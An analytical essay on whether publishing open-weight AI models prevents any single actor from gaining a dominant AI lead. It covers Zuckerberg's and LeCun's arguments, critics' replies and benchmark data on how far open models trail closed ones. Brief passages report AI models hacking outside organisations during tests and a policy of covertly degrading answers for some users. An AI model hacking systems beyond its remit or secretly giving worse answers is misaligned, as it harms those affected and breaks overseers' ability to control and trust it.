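# The argument that open AI models prevent an exclusive strategic advantage

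## What is Zuckerberg's argument that open models prevent a monopoly on AI power?

One worry about advanced artificial intelligence is that a single company or government might come to have AI that plans, advises, does research and hacks far better than anyone else's, and might use it to overpower the rest before they could catch up. The usual term for the extreme case is a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead big enough for its holder to take control of the whole world. An exclusive strategic advantage can be smaller. It is any lead in AI that one actor alone holds and that is large enough for that actor to overpower or outmanoeuvre rivals, and it counts as decisive if it would allow lasting dominance.

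Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wants to prevent a monopoly on AI power by spreading capable models as widely as possible, largely by publishing them. He made the case in a July 2024 open letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", and again, with some important changes, in a newspaper article and a long essay in the summer of 2026. Others, notably Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, reach the same conclusion on somewhat different grounds.

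A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. Zuckerberg and most other advocates call such models "open source", but strictly, open-source AI also requires the code, information about the training data and a free licence. Meta's models have long failed to meet that definition. According to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, wrote in July 2023 that Llama 2 was not open source because Meta restricted how people could use it.

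A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its owner's service, if at all. Time explained when the 2024 letter came out that keeping models closed lets companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic protect their intellectual property, monitor what customers do and cut off those who misuse the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of this control and cannot recall the copies. The frontier is the most capable models at a given time. Compute means the chips and running time that developers need to train and run models.

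### The 2024 letter

Zuckerberg published the letter together with the Llama 3.1 models, the largest of which Meta described as the first open model to reach the frontier. He began by recalling that in the early days of high-performance computing, the big technology companies each developed a closed version of the Unix operating system, and it was hard to imagine that any other approach could produce such advanced software. Linux, whose code anyone could modify for free, started out behind. As it gained users, it also gained contributors, and it eventually became the standard foundation of cloud computing and of most phones. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way, and he forecast that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025 onward.

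The analogy with Linux has a weak point. A programmer can improve a piece of Linux on a laptop and send the change back, so the system gets better through many small contributions. People who download Llama can adapt it and build tools around it, but they can't pool their laptops to train the next generation of the model. Somebody has to pay for each new training run and then decide to publish the result.

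Zuckerberg argued that Meta gives away little by releasing its models openly. AI development is so competitive, he said, that releasing any one model does not give rivals a large advantage over the next best model available at the time. He added that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so publishing them did not undercut its revenue as it would for a closed developer.

The claim that a developer loses little by releasing a model is plausible when several developers have similar capabilities. But in that case no developer has an exclusive advantage, and competition already prevents the monopoly that Zuckerberg wants openness to prevent. Release would matter most if one developer pulled far ahead, which is also when that developer would lose the most by releasing its model.

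Zuckerberg also argued that closing American models to keep the weights from China, as some people wanted, would not work. He said that China is good at espionage and that most technology companies are nowhere near secure enough to stop it from taking the weights. He thought a world of closed models would probably leave the best AI with "a small number of big companies plus our geopolitical adversaries", while startups, universities and small businesses went without.

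Andrea Miotti, who directs the AI safety group Control AI, told Time that Zuckerberg had admitted the technology was easy to steal and then proposed "to just give it to them for free". This doesn't fully answer Zuckerberg, because if thieves will get the weights anyway, publishing them gives those thieves nothing extra and benefits everyone else. But that assumes theft is inevitable, and companies could improve on the poor security Zuckerberg described in 2024. Theft also takes effort and yields one model at one moment, while publication reaches every government and criminal group at once, including the many that could not have stolen anything.

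The theft claim is also hard to reconcile with the fear of a monopoly. If foreign spies can take weights from any developer, no developer keeps sole possession of them for long. In the closed world the letter describes, only large companies and hostile states have the models. One can reasonably dislike that outcome, but it differs from one actor dominating the rest and would call for a different defence.

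Zuckerberg came closest to discussing power when he wrote about misuse. He argued that open models reduce unintentional harm because more people can inspect them and find their faults. For intentional harm, he relied on a balance of power in which everyone has models of a similar generation, so governments and institutions with more compute can check bad actors with less. For example, a fraudster and a bank might run the same model, but the bank can run many more copies of it.

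Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, objected at the time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". Chaudhry expected the most authoritarian states to repurpose models like Llama to entrench their own power. Chaudhry, who is originally from Pakistan, added that AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation threaten countries with young institutions and few resources much more than they threaten Silicon Valley.

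This objection seems right, and it applies to more than a few bad governments. If everyone has the same model, differences in AI power come mostly from compute, so those with the most chips can restrain those with fewer. Zuckerberg relies on that inequality to contain criminals, so he can't also expect published weights alone to contain whoever owns the most chips. Laws, elections, or several owners of roughly equal size might do that, but those are separate safeguards that could also exist with closed models.

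### The argument as premises

Zuckerberg never sets the argument out formally. The following version draws on the 2024 letter and the 2026 texts, and includes two premises (4 and 6) that he takes for granted in the letter.

1. If one actor alone holds the most capable AI, that actor can dominate everyone else, and this would be a bad outcome.
2. Keeping models closed does not keep them from strong adversaries, who can steal the weights. It mostly shuts out small companies, universities and the public.
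3. Publishing a model costs its developer little, because competitors are close behind anyway.
4. Some developer able to train very capable models will go on publishing their weights.
5. The published models will be close enough to the best closed ones that no closed developer has an overpowering lead.
6. Those who download the weights can also run them on a scale that matters.
7. When many actors have similar AI they restrain one another, and defenders can contain those who use it to do harm.

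Conclusion: publishing capable models prevents an exclusive strategic advantage, and does so at an acceptable risk.

The conclusion depends on the last four premises. Someone could reject the claim about theft and still accept the conclusion, since that claim only shows that the closed alternative is worse than it looks. The claim that release is cheap matters mainly as a reason to believe that developers will keep releasing models. If they stop releasing strong ones, or if the released models lag too far behind or need more compute than most people can get, one actor could still hold a dominant lead while millions of people download models freely. And if wide access leads actors to harm rather than restrain each other, there would be no monopoly, but the world might be no safer.

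### The 2026 article and essay

In *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Wall Street Journal, 28 July 2026), Zuckerberg turned from today's models to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. He argued that if only a handful of institutions have it, they will gain a controlling influence over the economy, science and politics, which will limit people's ability to choose their own future even if the institutions mean well. His remedy was to give superintelligence to everyone, with "balance of power as the foundation of safety" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). He allowed for exceptions, and asked governments and other institutions to coordinate on how to deploy capable models responsibly where there are biological risks.

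Two weeks later he published the full version, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a roughly 6,500-word essay. It makes its central argument with three thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. If only one person had superhuman hacking ability, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had it, people would use it to find and fix the weaknesses in all their systems. If only one business had superintelligence, it would outcompete all others, but if every business had it, the world would be more dynamic and prosperous.

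PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, pointed out that Zuckerberg compares monopoly with equal access and skips the case in between, where access is broad but unequal. This omission is serious because the case in between is the likely one. Someone who accepts all three of his comparisons can conclude only that equal access is better than monopoly, not that publishing models or selling cheap subscriptions to them brings about equal access.

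The examples are also less alike than they appear. A judge decides between two superintelligent lawyers under rules that both sides accept, but there is no judge when a criminal group attacks a hospital's computers. The result then depends on whether the same AI helps attackers or defenders more, and Miotti had already objected in 2024 that an attacker needs to get lucky only once.

The essay gives a better argument for the first premise than the letter does. Zuckerberg writes that people's values conflict, so any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others' and could not be benevolent to everyone. If he is right, a monopoly would be bad even if the developer were careful and well-meaning, and technical work to make AI systems follow human values would not fix the problem. Someone could accept this argument and still think that a flawed monopolist might be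 less bad than some of the alternatives, but the argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes to trust a single developer.

Zuckerberg grants that releasing capable models carries risks, but he argues that the most dangerous scenario would be "leading AI labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves", however responsible their reasons sound. He thinks a lab that did so would be on the way to a superintelligence that no other system could check. This scenario involves a model that no outsider can use at all. A closed model sold to the public is a milder case because customers get its abilities, though they depend on the owner's prices and permission. The essay tends not to distinguish between the two cases.

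Zuckerberg also concedes that publishing models might not prevent one route to dominance. An AI system that improved its own efficiency could, in theory, get 100 times as much intelligence or more out of each gigawatt of power. Its owner might then command more intelligence than everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute. Previously published models would be of little use against that advantage. He hopes that several laboratories would reach this stage at about the same time, and that most compute would keep serving people's own goals.

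Critics thought Zuckerberg was worried about the wrong thing. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's own models had hacked another company. The technology newsletter Platformer observed that Zuckerberg feared somebody else monopolizing AI systems more than people losing control of them. He had said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others talked about.

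### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The most important change from the letter to the essay is in who restrains whom. The letter relies on large institutions to keep small bad actors in check, while in the essay Zuckerberg wants a balance of power "that favors individuals", in which ordinary people also check companies and governments. This partly answers Chaudhry. However, in the section on misuse, Zuckerberg still holds the old idea, writing that defenders such as the police and the military must always have more power and resources than those they guard against, and in some cases better models. It's hard to see how individuals can have the advantage over the state while the state has the advantage over dangerous individuals, when nobody can tell in advance which individuals are dangerous.

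The means changed as well. The letter was about weights. The essay is mostly about access, in the form of personal AI agents that Meta will run for billions of people, free or at low cost. Publishing weights is now one method among several, and the commitment is a modest one: Meta "will resume releasing some open source models soon". For the question of monopoly this makes a great difference. A person with a copy of the weights keeps the model whatever Meta decides later, while a person with an account has the use of it for as long as Meta allows. A billion accounts with one company would spread the benefits of AI very widely and leave the power over it in one place. (Zuckerberg does promise a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information, but this protects privacy and has no bearing on who controls the model.)

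He also became more willing to let somebody have a lead. In the letter he played down what a developer gives up by releasing a model, but in the essay he describes even a two-month advantage as incredibly valuable. He supports American export controls on chips, with the stated aim of slowing foreign developers. He wants laboratories to give the US government access to new models while they are still being trained, and accepts that the government might need some period of advantage in using them. One can reasonably want both wide access among citizens and a lead over rival states, but this is a narrower position than "superintelligence for everyone", and from the viewpoint of any other country it includes a temporary exclusive advantage for the United States.

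Zuckerberg held firm or went further on other points. He opposed restrictions on foreign open-weight models and defended distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to transfer part of its ability cheaply. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, noted that the US government had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models. Zuckerberg's defence of distillation does fit the anti-monopoly argument, because distillation helps those who are behind to catch up.

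### Will someone keep releasing strong models?

Meta's conduct is a fair test of the fourth premise, because no other large American company had argued as strongly for open models or released such capable ones.

The 2024 forecast failed. In *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, Kahn (2026) recalls that critics widely panned Llama 4, which came out in April 2025. Meta later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions of the model to raise its published test scores. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote, in a discussion of superintelligence, that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with the enthusiasm of the year before. Meta reorganised its research under a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and released the unit's first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. At first,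 outsiders could use it only through Meta's own apps, apart from a private preview for selected partners. Kahn remarks that this made it even more proprietary than the models that rivals sold.

Meta said it hoped to open later versions of Muse Spark, and Zuckerberg promised new open models in the Muse family (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). Meta returned to open models on the day of the August essay, when it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model distilled from Muse Spark (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, 2026). Muse Glimmer is much smaller than the leading models of Meta's rivals and can run on a personal computer with a single graphics card (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push*, 2026). It is useful to developers,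 but a model this small can hardly offset anyone's lead at the frontier. Meta's promise to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, "in coming weeks" mattered more.

Meta kept that promise on 15 October 2026, a little over nine weeks later, when it released the weights under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it is the same model. It has 816 billion parameters (another word for weights) and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets many developers use the model for free. The model is therefore open-weight but not strictly open source.

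By then, though, it was no longer Meta's best model. Three days earlier, Meta had launched the models announced in *Muse Wonder* (2026), which it called its most capable, and offered them only through its paid developer service and coding product. The same announcement mentions Muse Spark 1.3, a newer version than the one Meta was about to open. Meta thus publishes a strong model once it has a stronger one to sell, roughly as the letter's critics would have predicted.

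Zuckerberg has given reasons for holding models back. On a July 2025 earnings call quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, he said his thinking had not particularly changed and that Meta had always released some models and kept others. He said some models were becoming so big that few others could practically use them, and he wondered whether sharing those would mainly help competitors. He also expected new safety concerns as AI approached superintelligence. The August essay's only explanation for resuming open releases was that the new laboratory was now up and running.

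Zuckerberg's point that Meta never released everything is fair, so Meta did not break an absolute promise. His point about size looks weaker after October 2026, when Meta advertised that Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers and listed several companies that would host it for customers. His worry about helping competitors is more revealing, because in 2024 he had argued that a release gives competitors little. A year later, with Llama behind its rivals, he was no longer sure. The Next Web (2026) similarly interpreted the closing of Muse Spark as the act of a company that could not risk sharing its innovations while it was trying to catch up.

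Meta's finances point in both directions. According to PPC Land, the company took in $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $31.08 billion on capital investment, which left free cash flow of only $784 million. A company that lives on advertising gains when AI is cheap and everywhere, and free models put pressure on rivals that sell access. Zuckerberg also has a long grievance against Apple, whose control of the iPhone limits what Meta can build, and he wrote in 2024 that he did not want to depend on another company's closed platform again. But heavy spending creates a need for revenue, and Meta now sells access to models too. The reason he gave in 2024 for expecting Meta to stay open, that it wasn't in that business, has mostly gone. (He had used the same reasoning against closed developers, suggesting that their warnings about open models might serve their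 sales. That suspicion is as fair as the one against Meta, and settles as little about who is right.)

None of this refutes the fourth premise, which requires only that somebody keeps publishing open models. While Meta's flagship was closed, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot kept releasing open models that, in Nolan's words, were getting "uncomfortably close to the American frontier". Meta's claim for Muse Spark Open is likewise limited to US models. The supply of open models has therefore already continued after one major publisher changed its mind. But Zuckerberg's reasons for caution also apply to other developers, which should worry advocates of the argument. As models get more capable, they will tend to cost more to train, be worth more to competitors and raise harder safety questions, and Chinese developers will face those pressures at about the same time as American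 ones.

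## How does Yann LeCun's version differ, and would wide access produce a balance?

Yann LeCun also wants capable models to be open, but his main worry is that a few companies will decide what everyone reads and learns, whereas Zuckerberg worries that one actor could overpower all the others.

LeCun made the argument in a speech at UN Open Source Week 2026, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). People already ask AI assistants questions instead of consulting a primary source or a library. LeCun expects that assistants in smart glasses will eventually hear and see whatever their owners do, so that nearly all information will reach people through them. He holds that no AI system can be unbiased, so if a handful of American and Chinese companies own the assistants, their biases will shape opinion, culture and politics everywhere. He argues that a society needs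 many different assistants for the same reason it needs a varied press. But most countries lack the money or the talent to build a leading language model, so LeCun concludes that the variety can only come from open models that anyone can adapt.

LeCun had made much the same case in October 2023, when he still led AI research at Meta. DailyAI reported that the physicist Max Tegmark had posted that snark and corporate lobbying alone could not refute the arguments for existential risk from AI. LeCun responded with a post aimed at three prominent researchers who had warned of such risks, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he told them their fear-mongering gave ammunition to corporate lobbyists. Futurism quotes him accusing the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to "perform a regulatory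 capture of the AI industry", meaning to get rules written to suit themselves. He wrote that the real catastrophe would be that "a small number of companies will control AI". Bengio replied in Business Insider that it was dangerous to dismiss the risks "without any strong evidence that it can't happen".

In 2023 LeCun's view suited his employer, Meta. He has kept that view since leaving the company, and he told the UN that he had failed to persuade Meta's leaders to back a global open model. He now chairs AMI Labs, which is betting on a different kind of AI from today's language models, so he has a new stake in the belief that the current leaders in AI can be overtaken.

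In his UN speech, LeCun predicts that open platforms will displace proprietary foundation models, the large general models on which others build their products, because open platforms are cheaper, more secure and easier to run locally. His precedent is the late 1990s, when anyone who started a website had to buy proprietary machines and operating systems from companies such as Sun Microsystems. A few years later, standard hardware running open-source software had wiped those products out. He calls the same shift in foundation models inevitable. On his account, then, the main danger is that governments will prevent it by restricting open models.

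The Linux precedent supports LeCun's argument less than he suggests. Linux won, but a few very large companies own most of the cloud infrastructure that runs on it. When software becomes a commodity, power can move to whoever owns a scarcer resource. Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, wrote in *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026) that truly commoditised intelligence is "very far from realization with compute in such short supply".

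### Project Tapestry

People who download a model can't work together to train the next one, which weakens Zuckerberg's comparison with Linux. LeCun thinks publishing weights alone gives the publisher too much control: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." His plan to address this is Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance (2026), a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched in April 2026 with him as chief science adviser.

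The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) describes the design. Every partner receives a shared base model and trains it further on its own data and computers. The partner sends back only the changes to the weights, so its data never leaves. The project reviews and merges these changes, sends out the improved base, and the cycle repeats. Each partner can also make and keep its own version. Christopher Nguyễn, one of the organisers, calls the aim "anti-capture", meaning that no participant should lose the model because somebody else changed strategy. Meta's change of strategy in April gave its users some reason to want this protection.

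The first results came on 1 September. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), organisations in India, Australia and the United States trained models together without moving any training data. Halving the number of merges while keeping total training the same made the result about a third worse. The Indian site, which had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished first and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. This is a problem for a coalition whose members have unequal resources, because the strongest may gain least from sharing.

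Another finding is that further training on culturally specific data changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. If that result holds up, a country could download an open model, adapt it to its own culture and still get an assistant that behaves much like the original, which would limit the variety LeCun hopes for. Better methods may or may not fix this, and the Tapestry project is working on it. Tapestry is not yet a counterweight to anyone, as it plans a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and a frontier-scale effort in the summer of 2027 at the earliest, if it can find the compute, data and money.

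### How far LeCun's argument bears on a strategic lead

LeCun's argument is mainly about control of information, and most of it would hold even if AI never got much more capable than it is today. It does cover one route to domination, because a company that filtered most of a country's news could sway its elections. But a developer whose AI was far better than anyone else's at hacking or weapons research would not need to influence what people read. It could keep that system to itself, and the public would not be protected by having thousands of different open assistants.

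LeCun does not address this case, apparently because he doubts that it will arise soon. He told the UN that language models mostly store and repeat knowledge, that they can invent things "a little bit" only in coding and mathematics, and that AI's ability to improve itself hardly extends beyond those fields. He seems to underestimate the models. In August, as Platformer noted, Anthropic reported that an unreleased model had made substantial progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. His exception for coding also weakens his argument, because a large enough lead in coding is also a lead in hacking.

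The best recent evidence for LeCun's side is about access. In June 2026 the US government restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and required a licence for any foreign national to use them. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* recounts that Anthropic then disabled Fable 5 for all users. The restriction was temporary, but it helped prompt the British government to study what losing access to the best American models would cost (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Nobody can disable a downloaded model this way. How much that helps depends on the model's quality, and LeCun himself says that people will just use the best system available.

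### What other advocates add

The broadest statement of support is Microsoft's open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, but not Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes the letter as an attempt to prevent US limits on open-weight models. The signers argue that open weights free customers from dependence on one supplier, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect.

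The letter doesn't commit its signers to publish anything, which may be why companies that keep their best models closed could sign it. The signers also have money at stake. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open-weight models could raise chip sales for companies like Nvidia, and Lambert adds that Nvidia wants to avoid depending on a few giant customers who might design their own chips. The second interest does give Nvidia a real reason to prevent concentration.

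Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a more expensive proposal in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He wants a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, with frontier-scale compute and access to the best models, so that top scientists can work at the frontier without joining a secretive company. He does not favour openness regardless of the risks, and he accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons. But he criticises an Anthropic policy, since reversed, that could worsen a model's answers without telling the user when the user seemed to be training a competing system. He objects that the company assumed it was entitled to make that decision. He concedes that his commons could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories. The commons would therefore not close a large lead, but it would give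 the public more people able to recognise one.

The investors Gavin Baker and David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, make the most general argument. TechFeed summarises Baker as saying that if AI is dangerous, the only choices are to restrict it to a few companies and politicians or to spread it as widely as possible. Sacks says frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". Unlike LeCun's argument, theirs doesn't depend on the dangers being small, since the more powerful AI is, the worse it would be for one group to hold it.

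Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this a false choice. He wrote that courts protect weak people better than mob justice does, because good institutions give power to rules rather than to individuals. He also listed rules that exempt smaller companies, and doubts that open weights spread power far while compute is concentrated. Sacks replied that a licensing agency would create queues and hold America back in its competition with China. Amodei is right that there are more than two options, but his requires an institution strong enough to restrain the leading laboratories and independent enough to avoid capture by them, and nobody has built one yet.

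### Would the many holders check one another?

Actors with similar AI will restrain each other only if they can see what the others are doing and respond before the damage is done. Companies competing for customers can often do this, and states sometimes can. It is much harder when an attack is anonymous and takes years to defend against.

Amodei made this objection in his reply to the industry letter, published by Anthropic (2026). He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable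 models, open or closed, and did not ask for a ban on open-weight models.

Nick Bostrom had described the general problem in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He wrote that if it became cheap to engineer a destructive microorganism but stayed prohibitively expensive to protect against one, the chance of avoiding a release would fall as the number of independent actors grew. If each of *n* actors has an independent chance *p* of releasing the organism in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a made-up *p* of one in 10,000, the yearly risk is about 0.1 percent for ten actors and about 63 percent for 10,000. Fear of retaliation may lower *p* for governments and companies, but it does little to deter someone who expects to stay anonymous or doesn't mind dying.

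The advocates' main reply is that defenders get the same tools, which the industry letter argues they need to detect and respond to attacks that use advanced AI. This is a good argument for software, where one team can find a flaw and send the repair to millions of machines. It is weaker for biology, because even if a model designs a vaccine quickly, people still have to test, manufacture and deliver it. Defenders can also get capable models without open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given selected defenders early access to models with strong hacking abilities, which gives defence a head start but lets the company choose who counts as a defender.

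LeCun replies that the dangers of cyberattacks and bioweapon recipes are "very widely overstated". He compares limiting access to AI with limiting the printing press in the 15th century, and calls it "medieval obscurantism". He may be right about biology, but he gives no evidence for it in the speech. The comparison also assumes that AI only spreads knowledge, but AI agents, unlike a printing press, can carry out instructions.

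Zuckerberg says developers should adjust their precautions if AI enables new biological attacks. This could work for the assistants that Meta runs on its own computers, where it can change the rules quickly, but not for weights that people have already downloaded. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objected that Zuckerberg never explains how to handle a harm that allows no second chance, such as an engineered pandemic.

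Whether a given model helps attackers or defenders more is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between hacking and biology. Both sides say they want evidence, but Amodei wants it from tests before release, while the signers want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm may be tolerable when the risk is a flaw in a web browser, but when the risk is a pandemic, protections would come only after one had begun.

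Newton's main objection is that Zuckerberg puts distributing AI ahead of controlling it. Newton supports this with recent cases in which Anthropic and OpenAI models hacked outside organisations during tests. If developers can't reliably control their own models, distributing more copies won't obviously help. An advocate of wide access can fairly answer that these were closed models, held by the few companies that are supposed to be careful. The cases therefore count against trusting those companies as well as against giving everyone the same systems.

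Bostrom thought the possibility that AIs might restrain one another was a weak argument for openness. Systems built from the same template may all have the same flaw, and openness makes shared templates more likely. Tapestry, with its common base, would have this problem too. Competition among AIs would also not necessarily serve people. Bostrom remarks that competition among modern humans did little for the other human species of their time. Researchers can already test whether models adapted from one base fail in the same ways, but they can't test in advance whether a balance among much more capable systems would last.

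### What a narrower lead costs

Bostrom largely agrees with the advocates that openness makes monopoly less likely. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data, more of them stay near the frontier, and a small group is less likely to capture the benefits. He makes an exception for cases where hardware is plentiful and only one last idea is missing, because openness then lets a tiny group add that idea to everyone else's published work and take the lead. Zuckerberg's own scenario of a sudden hundredfold gain in efficiency resembles this exception.

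Bostrom worries more about the race between developers. Suppose that making an advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after it is otherwise finished, or makes it run 100 times slower. A developer with a long lead can accept that, but one with rivals just behind would lose its lead, and the more rivals there are, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without the safeguards. By "openness" Bostrom meant publishing code, algorithms and ideas as they arise, so releasing finished weights should intensify the race less than he feared. The leading closed laboratories are also already racing each other. Willison notes that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

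Still, advocates of open models can't avoid a trade-off. A leader could use its months of lead to exploit an exclusive advantage, or to stop and fix a dangerous system without being overtaken. Open models shorten the lead, leaving less time for either. Measuring the lead can't settle how long it should be, because that depends partly on whether one is more afraid of a leader who abuses it or of a crowd of developers under too much competitive pressure to slow down.

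## Do open models catch up fast enough to stop a lead from becoming decisive?

Researchers can measure how much open models shorten the lead, at least for models that the public can use. They usually measure the lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. To find it, they run both kinds of model on the same benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with scores) and check when a closed model first reached the best open model's score. If that was four months ago, the lag is four months.

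This method measures how old open models' current capabilities are, but it can't predict when those models will match today's best closed model.

### The lag in general capability

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it estimated that open models had been three months behind on average since January 2023. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months, with an average gap of 8 points on the index. The first figure averages almost three years and the second only five months, so together they aren't clear evidence that the gap is widening.

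The four-month figure also favors open models because it counts a statistical tie as catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months. Epoch separately estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, so six months is probably closer to the real lag than four.

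*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, gives the newest estimate, based on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but it grew by a day every day because no better open model came out. Any single figure therefore depends a good deal on how recently a strong open model appeared. Raschka's figures for some earlier releases show no obvious trend, at 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

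(In Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a half-joking company blog post from June, the trend line of one index reached a lag of zero on 3 December 2026, the very day Raschka published. Doubleword did warn that a single benchmark doesn't give a complete picture, and it repeated the analysis for 18 of them.)

Government testers have found longer lags. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied about two months. CAISI used nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. It assumed that a model's chance of solving a task rises with the model's ability and falls with the task's difficulty. Educational testers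 use the same method to compare students.

Most of the difference came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. DeepSeek V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in competition mathematics. It fell well behind on two tests with private tasks, scoring 46 percent against 63 percent in abstract reasoning and 44 percent against 60 percent in rewriting programs in another language. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to lead, so its results deserve as much suspicion as DeepSeek's. But it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

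Private tests matter because developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises the score by more than it improves the model. Closed developers can do this too, but Epoch cites evidence that open models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and warns that its own estimates may therefore understate the gap.

### The lag in hacking

Hacking is one of the few abilities that a leader could use directly to disable its rivals. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step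 attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, on a hacking version of Epoch's index. Longer lags also appear in other fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in visual reasoning, which Epoch tested with photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

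The narrowing that AISI found may not last. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released no later than February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed, and AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat them. The lag can be measured only after an open model catches up, so the figures can show a short lag while the leader pulls away.

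### Kimi K3

The estimates diverged most over Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as writing that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

There was evidence that open models were catching up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and ranked first in blind voting by developers on website code. Mozilla advocates open AI, but it also reports that K3 was clearly behind Claude Fable 5 in professional knowledge work and that vendors ran most of these tests themselves.

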